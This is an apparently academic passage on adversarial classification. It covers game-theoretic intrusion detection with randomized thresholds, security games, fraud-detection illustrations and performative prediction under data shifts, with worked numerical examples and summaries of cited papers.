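In effect, the intruder imitates the 62.5% of normal users whose behaviour would be most rewarding, since 1/1.6 = 0.625. The proportions can fail to hold for the most rewarding behaviour. If the penalty for detection is small compared with the rewards, the defender always flags that behaviour, and the intruder may choose it more often than the formula gives.

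### A random threshold on the reward

The defender can produce these odds using only threshold rules, by flagging medium and heavy use with probability 0.4, only heavy use with probability 0.4, and nobody with probability 0.2. Equivalently, the defender can draw a number uniformly at random between 1 and 3.5 and flag every behaviour whose reward exceeds it.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that for any equilibrium, there is another with the same payoffs in which the defender randomizes only among thresholds on the reward. The main step is to show that a more rewarding behaviour is never less likely to be flagged. If heavy use were less likely to be flagged than medium use, the intruder would never choose medium use, so the defender would have no reason to flag it. This result makes an equilibrium much easier to compute, because n behaviours allow 2ⁿ possible classifiers but at most n + 1 distinct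 threshold rules.

The defender needs the likelihood ratio to decide which behaviours are worth flagging some of the time, and the reward to decide how often. Medium and heavy use are both 1.6 times as common among intruders as among normal users, and with these costs the Bayes cut-off is (0.8 · 1)/(0.2 · 2.5) = 1.6. Both behaviours lie exactly on the cut-off, so a Bayes classifier for these distributions may flag both, either or neither. As with the six points, most of these rules would fail once the attacker responded to them.

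Rarity alone therefore doesn't make a behaviour more suspicious. If only one normal user in a million were a heavy user, the defender would still flag heavy use 80% of the time at equilibrium. Flagging it every time would drive the intruder away from heavy use, and the defender would then raise a few false alarms without catching anyone. But letting some heavy users pass would reduce the defender's losses only slightly, so a cautious defender could flag them all.

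When there are several features, the defender should combine them the same way the intruder's reward does. Logistic regression separates the classes with a flat boundary, which is the wrong shape if equally rewarding behaviours lie along a curve.

### Committing first

Suppose now that the defender chooses a rule and the intruder learns it before acting. The table shows the defender's loss for each threshold. The other fixed rules do worse than the best threshold.

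| Rule | Intruder's best reply | Intruder's payoff | False alarms among normal users | Defender's loss per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nobody | Heavy use | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Flag heavy use | Medium use | 2 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Flag medium and heavy use | Light use | 1 | 40% | 0.52 |
| Flag everyone | Heavy use | 0.5 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Equilibrium mixture | Any | 1 | 20% | 0.36 |

The mixture beats the best fixed rule by 0.12 per user. It causes twice as many false alarms as flagging heavy use alone but halves the intruder's payoff. Randomising helps here because the intruder's best behaviour depends on the threshold, and the intruder has to choose a behaviour before the threshold is drawn. Against an attacker with a fixed budget, a designer with only two classes gains nothing from randomising.

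As in the triangle example, randomising stops helping if the other side sees the draw. Here, the defender's average loss would rise to 0.52. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a defender who varies which network links to monitor.

A defender who can commit to the odds in advance does no better than one who moves at the same time as the intruder. The defender's loss from false alarms doesn't depend on what the intruder does, so under any given rule the intruder's gain is the defender's loss. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and the equilibrium mixture minimises the defender's worst-case loss. With that mixture, the loss can't exceed 0.36 even if the intruder behaves irrationally.

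In other games, committing first can help the leader a lot. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the leader chooses between a and b, and a always gives the leader 1 more than b. If both players move at once, the leader plays a, the follower plays the best reply to a, and the leader gets 1. By committing to a coin toss between a and b, the leader can make another reply equally attractive to the follower and get 2.5 on average.

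Korzhyk and colleagues study games in which a defender assigns guards to targets, as police do with random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. The players' interests needn't be exactly opposed. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller group of them, and the attacker strikes only once, the defender's best odds to commit to are also part of a Nash equilibrium. The defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker has watched the checkpoints. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) therefore describes commitment as a way to narrow down the defender's equilibrium strategies in such games.

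*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) points out that randomising against strategic people can reduce errors only if the best fixed classifier still makes some. In the loan example, a published cut-off of 60 makes none. The paper adds that having two equally good classifiers favours randomising if nobody can game both with the same alteration.

### The numerical study

In the main simulation by Dritsoula and colleagues, users can access a server up to 100 times. Intruders make up 20% of users, and normal users access the server 20 times on average. An intruder gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for each false alarm.

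With these numbers, the intruder copies the top 21% of normal users, who make at least 23 accesses and about 25.5 on average. The intruder does this even though 100 accesses would be worth about four times as much. The defender catches only about 2% of intruders and flags fewer than 1% of normal users. Most of the classifier's value comes from the attacks it deters, so a low detection rate doesn't mean it is failing.

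Dritsoula and colleagues also varied the payoffs. As the reward per access rises, the intruder attacks more aggressively, and in the extreme case always attacks at full strength and accepts certain detection. As the false alarm cost rises, the defender raises the thresholds and the intruder's payoff increases in steps. In the three-behaviour example, the intruder gets 1 for any false alarm cost between 0.625 and about 1.56, and 2 from there up to 6.25. The intruder therefore often needs only a rough estimate of the defender's costs.

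Another simulation measures the value of a new sensor. The intruder attacks a valuable server zero, one or two times and also scans the network for other weak points. Fast scanning gives the intruder a reward of 4.1 but causes many failed connections, while careful scanning gives 2. Each attack on the server adds 1. Detection and false alarms each carry a penalty of 1. At first, the defender sees only the attacks on the server. With the new sensor, the defender also sees whether a user has many failed connections, as 20% of normal users do.

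The sensor helps most while the intruder doesn't know about it. Once both sides take it into account, the defender's payoff on the paper's scale is −5.17, compared with −5.46 without the sensor. The sensor then saves less than 0.06 per user, so it isn't worth buying if it costs more than that.

The sensor helps the defender only by reducing false alarms. With or without it, the defender always flags the most rewarding behaviour and the intruder's payoff is 5.1. Without the sensor, the defender has to flag everyone who accesses the server twice, including 9% of normal users. With it, the defender can spare those with few failed connections and flag only 1.8% of normal users. A sensor could be worth more where the intruder faces a larger penalty for detection, because the defender could then also use it to reduce the intruder's payoff.

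### Intruders with unknown aims

The defender may not know what the intruder is after. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow several types of intruder and assume that the defender knows only how likely each type is. For type i, let U_i(v) be the payoff from v if the defender misses it, and D_i(v) the amount by which detection lowers that payoff. To hold each type's payoff to at most G_i with as few false alarms as possible, the defender flags v with probability

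π(v) = the largest of 0 and (U_i(v) − G_i) / D_i(v) over all types i

The defender therefore only has to choose one number G_i for each type, however many behaviours there are. The best choice minimises

p · (average of G_i over the types) + (1 − p) · (average of false alarm cost · π(v) over normal users)

This function is convex and piecewise linear, so a linear program can minimise it. To apply the result, the defender draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every behaviour v for which π(v) is at least t. The threshold is still random, but it applies to π(v), the required probability of a flag, instead of the reward. With one type, U = R and D = c_d, this rule is the same as the random threshold on the reward.

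Suppose that half of the intruders in the three-behaviour example value light use at 3, medium use at 2 and heavy use at 1. The defender then does best to let these intruders have their full payoff of 3, because stopping them would mean flagging light use, which is what most normal users do. The other intruders also benefit, with their payoff rising from 1 to 2, because they now make up only 10% of users instead of 20% and the defender therefore flags only heavy use, with probability 0.4. Roussillon and Loiseau find the same two effects in a simulation with 101 behaviours and two types of intruder with opposite preferences.

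An exact linear program needs a constraint for every behaviour and type, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of behaviours. Roussillon and Loiseau instead minimise the average loss over a sample of labelled past users. The size of this program depends on the sample, and the defender doesn't have to estimate P_N or the share of each type separately. The probability that the result is exactly optimal approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows, but the rate can be slow. In simulations with four types and 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) behaviours, 100 examples were enough for a nearly optimal loss, but the result was never exactly optimal.

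They also give a method for a defender who starts without past data and adjusts each G_i after every user. Over T users, the defender's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed odds by at most a constant times √T, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of behaviours. The defender has to find out afterwards whether each user was an intruder, and of which type, which may be difficult when an intruder wasn't caught.

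Roussillon and Loiseau apply the sampling method to 284,807 card payments made in Europe in September 2013, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They replace the real fraudsters with one who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. The bank blocks a €700 payment about 90% of the time when ℓ = 0.6% and about 10% of the time when ℓ = 7.4%. A fraudster who attempts a €700 payment therefore gains an average of about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second.

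The payment amounts are real, but the fraudster's responses are hypothetical. The model ignores every feature in the data except the amount, and Roussillon and Loiseau present it as an illustration rather than a system that a bank could use.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

**Detection may cancel the intruder's reward.** A spammer gets nothing from a message that a spam filter hides. Roussillon and Loiseau's formula covers this case, which Dritsoula and colleagues say their own model doesn't fit. If detection in the three-behaviour example cancels the reward and carries no other penalty, the defender flags medium use with probability 1/2 and heavy use with probability 2/3. The intruder still gets 1, but no longer copies normal users in exact proportion. They choose heavy use 13% of the time and medium use 60%, a ratio of 2 to 9, while the ratio among normal users is 1 to 3. An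 intruder now loses more when flagged for heavy use than for medium use, so the defender needs fewer intruders among heavy users to justify flagging them.

**The penalty for detection may depend on the behaviour.** Tax fines, for example, usually rise with the sum hidden. If the penalty for heavy use were 10 instead of 2.5, a 20% chance of a flag would be enough to hold heavy users' payoff to 1. Medium use would still need a 40% chance. Heavy use would then be less likely to be flagged than medium use despite its higher reward, so a threshold on the reward would no longer be optimal.

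**The defender may misjudge the rewards.** Suppose heavy use is really worth 4 to the intruder and does the defender equal harm. Under the old odds it gives the intruder 2, so every intruder chooses it and the defender's loss rises from 0.36 to 0.56. A defender who knew the right value could have kept the loss to 0.43. The guarantee against irrational intruders doesn't help here, because it holds only if the defender knows how much harm each behaviour does.

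**The defender may misjudge normal behaviour.** This error matters less. In the example, odds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 remain best as long as medium and heavy users together make up less than 62.5% of normal users. They also remain best for any share of intruders between about 14% and 29%. But if normal users change their behaviour to avoid flags, as loan applicants do to get approved, the model no longer applies.

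The intruder needs more precise knowledge, since copying normal users in the right proportions requires knowing the share of intruders, the defender's costs and P_N. Korzhyk and colleagues find the assumption that an attacker knows the defender's payoffs hard to justify in practice. The attacker doesn't need to know those payoffs if the defender commits to odds that the attacker can observe. An intruder who gets the proportions wrong still receives 1 under the equilibrium odds, but the defender can then gain by changing those odds. For example, if heavy use becomes too common among intruders, the defender does better by flagging it every time.

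**The defender may see more than one action.** *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes a related game in which the defender watches a series of attacks on file and mail servers. The defender has to distinguish a spy, who wants the files and adapts to avoid detection, from a spammer, who doesn't adapt.

The likelihood ratio becomes useful again when the defender has many observations. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), the intruder chooses a distribution and incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. The defender sees n independent draws from it before making a single decision. At equilibrium the defender uses likelihood ratio tests, and the error rate falls exponentially with n. If normal behaviour is different enough from anything the intruder can choose, the error rate falls as fast as if the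 intruder always picked the distribution with the smallest penalty. More observations help the defender because this intruder can choose only distributions that differ from that of normal users, whereas one who sets each action individually can hide among normal users.

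## A classifier whose use shifts the data

The models of loan applicants, spammers and intruders start from what one person gains and pays. A designer who knows neither can still describe the outcome, because each classifier, once in use, produces its own data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory on this description. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from using the classifier with parameters θ, and define

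performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

When loan applicants raise their scores, only the inputs change. This is a special case, because using a classifier can also change the labels. For example, a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky makes that borrower more likely to default.

### Stable and optimal classifiers

Suppose class 0 follows N(0, 1) and class 1 follows N(2, 1). The best cut-off is 1, with an error rate of 15.9%. If the mean of class 0 rises by 1 for reasons unrelated to the classifier, the old cut-off misclassifies 32.9% of inputs. Retraining on the new data moves the cut-off to 1.5 and lowers the error rate to 30.9%, the lowest possible for that data.

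Suppose the shift depends on the classifier, and the mean of class 0 moves up by half the cut-off. A cut-off of 1 moves this mean to 0.5. The best cut-off for the shifted data is 1.25, but using it moves the mean to 0.625, which changes the best cut-off again.

| Cut-off | Error on the data used for training | Error after class 0 responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| 1.25 | 22.7% | 24.6% |
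| 1.31 | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| 1.33 (stable) | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.76 (optimal) | (not a result of retraining) | 23.0% |

Each round of retraining lowers the error on the current data but raises the error after the data shift in response. The cut-off settles at 1.33, where the classifier is stable, meaning that it is the best one for the data it produces. The optimal classifier, which has the lowest error after the shift it causes, has a cut-off of 0.76. Leaving the cut-off at 1 gives an error only 0.4 percentage points above the optimum, while retraining until nothing changes gives an error 2.3 points above it.

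A designer can't tell from the data alone whether a stable classifier is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal using the data it induces. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out that optimality involves a comparison with the data that other classifiers would have produced. In the loan example, every published cut-off from 55 to 60 is stable, but only 60 is optimal.

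Perdomo and colleagues show the same difference with a forecast that changes the outcome. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the forecast probability of a positive outcome is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + sθ)X, where s is the strength of the feedback. With squared loss, the stable θ is μ/(1 − s) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2s). If μ and s are both 0.2, the stable forecast for X = 1 is 75%, and the outcome occurs 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the outcome then occurs only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower expected loss because it makes the outcome more predictable.

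### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable classifier, and a stable classifier may not exist. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

Their main theorem gives conditions that rule this out. Suppose that changing the parameters by some distance moves the data, in ordinary Wasserstein distance, by at most s times as much. Suppose also that the loss curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two classifiers by at most sβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges quickly to the only stable classifier. If any of the conditions fails, there are examples in which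 retraining never converges.

A second theorem shows that if the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data move, the distance between the stable and optimal classifiers is at most 2Ls/γ. Retraining is therefore a reasonable substitute for optimising when the feedback is weak, but the theorem guarantees little when the feedback is strong.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on 18,357 credit records, letting borrowers alter three of ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

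### The shift as a push-forward

To find the optimal classifier, the designer has to predict how the data will change. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, do this with a push-forward. They draw an input U from a fixed distribution and apply a map T that depends on the classifier, so the observed input is Z = T(U; θ). The performative risk is then an average over U, whose distribution doesn't depend on θ. Differentiating the loss ℓ(T(U; θ); θ) by the chain rule gives two terms:

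gradient of the performative risk = average of ∂ℓ/∂θ + average of (∂T/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂z

The first term measures the effect of changing the classifier while the data stay fixed, and ordinary training uses only this term. The second measures the effect of the resulting change in the data. At the stable cut-off of 1.33, the first term is zero but the second is about 0.08. Lowering the cut-off by 0.1 therefore reduces the error, by about 0.7 percentage points.

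Training requires estimating the second term from a sample. An earlier method by Izzo and colleagues multiplies the loss of each observation by the derivative of its log density with respect to θ, which requires a formula for the density of the data. The push-forward estimator averages the second term directly, so it requires the map but not the density. It also requires a smooth loss in place of the classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1 on a single input.

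The push-forward estimate can also be much less noisy. Cyffers and colleagues compare the two for normal data and the squared loss ½‖z − θ‖². If the data have variance 1 in each of d coordinates and each parameter shifts its own coordinate by the same amount, their formulas give these variances for one entry of the estimate from a single observation:

| Coordinates d | Push-forward | Density-based | Density-based, best constant subtracted |
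| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,652 | 51 |

With ten coordinates, the density-based method needs 42 times as many observations as the push-forward method for the same precision. The density-based method multiplies the whole loss, which contains noise from every coordinate, by the noise in one coordinate, whereas the push-forward method uses only the slope of the loss in that coordinate. Subtracting a constant from the loss before multiplying helps, but the gap still grows with the number of coordinates, d. Cyffers and colleagues leave the comparison open for other losses and distributions.

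### A shift that makes classification harder

Following the gradient reliably leads to the optimum if the performative risk is convex. Earlier results guaranteed this only when the feedback was weak compared with the curvature of the loss. Cyffers and colleagues use a pricing example to show that the feedback doesn't have to be weak. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 2θ units at a price of θ. Its revenue, (100 − 2θ) · θ, has a single peak at a price of 25, and there would be a single peak however strongly customers reacted to the price. Retraining fails completely here because it treats demand as fixed, which makes a higher price always look better.

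For classification, they consider linear rules that predict 1 when the score θ·x is positive. Class 1 stays where it is and every input of class 0 moves by Πθ, where Π is a fixed matrix. With a surrogate loss φ and equally frequent classes,

performative risk = ½ · average of φ(θ·U₁) + ½ · average of φ(−θ·(U₀ + Πθ))

The paper first states the loss with the opposite sign, but its results use this version. The move raises the score of every class 0 input by θᵀΠθ. If Π is positive semidefinite, this amount is never negative, so the shift can only make class 0 harder to recognise.

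Convexity then follows for any convex, nonincreasing loss φ, such as the hinge or logistic loss. For a fixed input u₀, the score after the move is u₀·θ + θᵀΠθ, which is convex in θ. The class 0 loss is a convex, nondecreasing function of this score, so it is also convex in θ. The class 1 loss is convex because its score is linear in θ, and averaging preserves convexity. The proof holds for a shift of any strength. The same argument works if class 1 also moves in a direction that lowers its score.

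The theorem's further claim, that the risk is convex for the squared loss, is wrong. The proof squares a convex expression that can be negative, and such a square need not be convex. For example, if class 0 follows N(−4, 1), class 1 follows N(0, 1) and Π is 1, the risk is θ² + ½ + ½ · (θ² − 4θ + 1)², whose second derivative at θ = 2 is −4. The paper's illustration avoids the problem because its class 0 is centred at zero.

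### An attacker whose budget grows with the weights

The class 0 shift is also a worst-case attack. Assume that Π is symmetric and positive definite, and let an attacker choose any move Δ with

ΔᵀΠ⁻¹Δ ≤ θᵀΠθ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no such move raises the score by more than θᵀΠθ, and the move Δ = Πθ achieves exactly that. Since a higher score never reduces the loss on class 0,

performative risk = ½ · average of φ(θ·U₁) + ½ · average of [largest φ(−θ·(U₀ + Δ)) over the allowed Δ]

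Minimising the performative risk is therefore a min-max problem, as in robust classification, except that the attacker can move only class 0 and the budget depends on the classifier. If Π is c times the identity matrix, the attacker can move inputs a distance of c‖θ‖. Doubling the weights doubles this distance and quadruples the rise in the score, whereas with a fixed budget the rise would only double.

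A penalty on movement leads to the same shift, much as it did for Brückner and Scheffer's senders. If a member of class 0 gains one unit for each point of score and incurs a penalty of ½ · ΔᵀΠ⁻¹Δ for moving, the net gain is largest at Δ = Πθ. Borrowers in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation respond in this way, with the sign reversed because their score predicts default. In class 0, a person who wants a better score and an attacker who wants an error both try to raise the score. Raising the cut-off restored the original accuracy for the lender, but it can't do so here because class 1 doesn't move.

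The designer can weaken the attack by using smaller weights, which is what regularisation does. Take the bell curves N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), with a rule that predicts 1 when θx is positive, and let class 0 move up by θ/2. With the logistic loss, the results are approximately:

| Choice of θ | Weight | Shift of class 0 | Error after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best without a shift | 2 | 1 | 33% |
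| Stable | 1.25 | 0.63 | 26% |
| Optimal | 0.9 | 0.45 | 23% |

All three rules have their cut-off at 0, so they classify any given input identically and differ only in how far they make class 0 move. A weight close to zero would bring the error down to 15.9%, but minimizing the logistic loss doesn't lead to such a small weight, because the loss is lower when correct scores are confident. Shrinking the weights helps only if people respond to the size of the weights and not just to the decision, which is plausible if, for example, the score sets an interest rate.

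Cyffers and colleagues also bound the optimal weights. Because φ is convex, a rule for which the average of θ·U₁ and −θ·(U₀ + Πθ) is negative does no better than setting all weights to zero. The optimum must therefore satisfy θᵀΠθ ≤ θ·(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. If Π is c times the identity, class 0 moves a distance c‖θ‖, which at the optimum is at most the distance between the means, so stronger feedback forces the weights towards zero.

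A standard ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of θ, shrinks all weights. The term θᵀΠθ shrinks only the weights on features that people can shift, so the designer can still rely on the other features.

### Simulated shifts

Cyffers and colleagues compared their method with gradient training that ignores the second term, the same training with a ridge penalty, and the density-based method. In the first test, the two classes were normally distributed in the plane with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each method took 100 steps with 1,000 observations per step. All methods did equally well without feedback. With feedback, the methods that estimated the second term were more accurate. Adding the ridge penalty recovered part of the difference in accuracy, although it uses no information about the shift.

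In a second test, the data had seven coordinates, two of which shifted, with strengths of 0.1 and 3. When the data's standard deviation was small, the density-based method was too unstable to learn. The method's variance contains a term that grows as the standard deviation shrinks, unless the shifted mean matches the parameters.

The real data were house prices, which the classifier sorted into high and low. Three features that a seller might adjust, such as the number of bedrooms, shifted in proportion to the classifier's weights on them. Over 20 runs of 15 steps with 18,000 observations each, the push-forward method outperformed training that ignored the feedback, by a margin that grew with the strength of the shift. Full retraining diverged in every test with more than negligible feedback.

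In all these tests, the data shifted according to the same linear formula that the method assumes. The tests therefore show how much the second term helps a designer who has the right formula, but they can't show whether sellers or borrowers follow that formula.

### Learning before the shift has happened

A designer often gets only one attempt at choosing a classifier, using data collected before it is deployed. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) ask when such data are enough. They call a family of classifiers learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, almost always finds a member whose performative risk is close to the lowest in the family. The algorithm may use knowledge of how each classifier shifts the data, but it doesn't know the original distribution.

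The first kind of shift changes the labels. If p is the original probability of label 1 for an input, the new probability is a₁p + a₂ when the classifier predicts 1 and a₃p + a₄ when it predicts the other label. The designer can compute an unbiased estimate of the performative risk from the original data by working out how often each prediction would be wrong after the shift. Every family of classifiers learnable without feedback remains learnable under such a shift.

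In one of their examples, a pessimistic diagnosis makes a disease more likely to progress. Suppose it raises the probability from p to 0.8p + 0.2, while an optimistic diagnosis changes nothing. Predicting progression is then wrong with probability 0.8 · (1 − p), and predicting recovery is wrong with probability p. The most accurate rule predicts progression whenever p is above 44%, including for some patients who would probably have recovered. Any cut-off between 37.5% and 50% is stable, so the resulting data would give no reason to change it. If every pessimistic diagnosis came true, predicting progression for everyone would be 100% accurate. Low performative risk is therefore a poor goal when the designer cares about the outcome as well as the prediction.

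Retraining can fail even when the formula is known. In a test on credit data, with labels redrawn after each round, Kirev and colleagues found a shift under which retraining oscillated between two classifiers. Predicting label 1 changed that label's probability from p to 0.8p, and predicting the other label changed it to 0.48p + 0.52. When p is below 62.5%, each prediction makes the opposite label the more likely one, so retraining keeps reversing the prediction.

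Kirev and colleagues extend the result to shifts in the inputs under two main conditions. The shift may multiply the density at any point by at most a fixed factor, and that factor may depend on the classifier only through its prediction there. Moving a normal class by Πθ violates both conditions, because the density ratio has no upper limit and depends on the weights. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the model of Cyffers and colleagues. (They added the second condition to correct an error in their first proof.)

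### Does the designer know the shift?

Perdomo and colleagues expect the map from classifiers to data to be unknown in general. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies problems by how much the designer knows about that map.

Misjudging the strength of the shift may do little harm. In the first example, a designer who expects class 0 to move up by half the cut-off sets the cut-off at 0.76. If class 0 doesn't move at all, the error is 16.5%, compared with the lowest possible 15.9%. If it moves by a quarter of the cut-off, the error is 19.6%, compared with 19.2%.

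Misjudging which feature people can change is more serious. Suppose two independent features each have class means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1, and members of class 0 can raise one of them by 2. A designer who identifies that feature and ignores it has an error of 15.9%. A designer who ignores the other feature instead relies entirely on one that no longer separates the classes, and has an error of 50%.

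More data from before deployment can't resolve such doubts. Kirev and colleagues consider a designer who knows only an interval for each of the four numbers in the label shift. For every learning algorithm, there is a case where, with probability at least one half, the excess error is at least a quarter of the intervals' combined length. If the lengths add up to 0.2, that bound is 5 percentage points, however large the sample.

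The designer can instead learn the shift by deploying several classifiers in turn. Cyffers and colleagues estimate Π by regressing the position of class 0 on the weights of past classifiers, and in their seven-dimensional test this worked almost as well as knowing Π. But the method needs roughly as many deployments as there are features, and they have no proof that it converges. The simulated shift was also linear, as the regression assumes.

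Such a regression may also attribute drift from outside causes to the classifier if the weights and the data both happen to change steadily. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that respond to the classifier while also drifting for other reasons. The sample may also be unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an app's existing users from all its potential users. In its worst case, the existing users' behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them.

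In a later paper, *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025) are much less optimistic about estimating the shift. They call it "generally infeasible", partly because many systems go into use only once, after training is complete. They also report that no available dataset contains a real performative shift, so their experiments, like the earlier ones, use simulated shifts.

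One proposal is to choose a ridge penalty instead of estimating the full map from the deployed model to the data that results. In the main model studied, a linear regression predicts a number, and using a coefficient θ adds bθ to the true coefficient θ*. Repeated retraining on plentiful data then converges to θ*/(1 − b), which is 25% too large when b is 0.2. If the features are uncorrelated, with variance 1 and the same b for each, a ridge penalty equal to b restores the coefficients to exactly θ*. In general, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the feedback.

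This result concerns the model's performance on data without the shift, rather than its performative risk, to avoid rewarding self-fulfilling predictions. On house prices and law school grades, with 4,000 examples per round, the best penalty rose with the strength of the feedback, as predicted. With only 100 examples per round on the law school data, it fell as the feedback grew stronger. The designer doesn't need the full map, but still needs a rough idea of how strongly people respond and enough data for the rule to apply.
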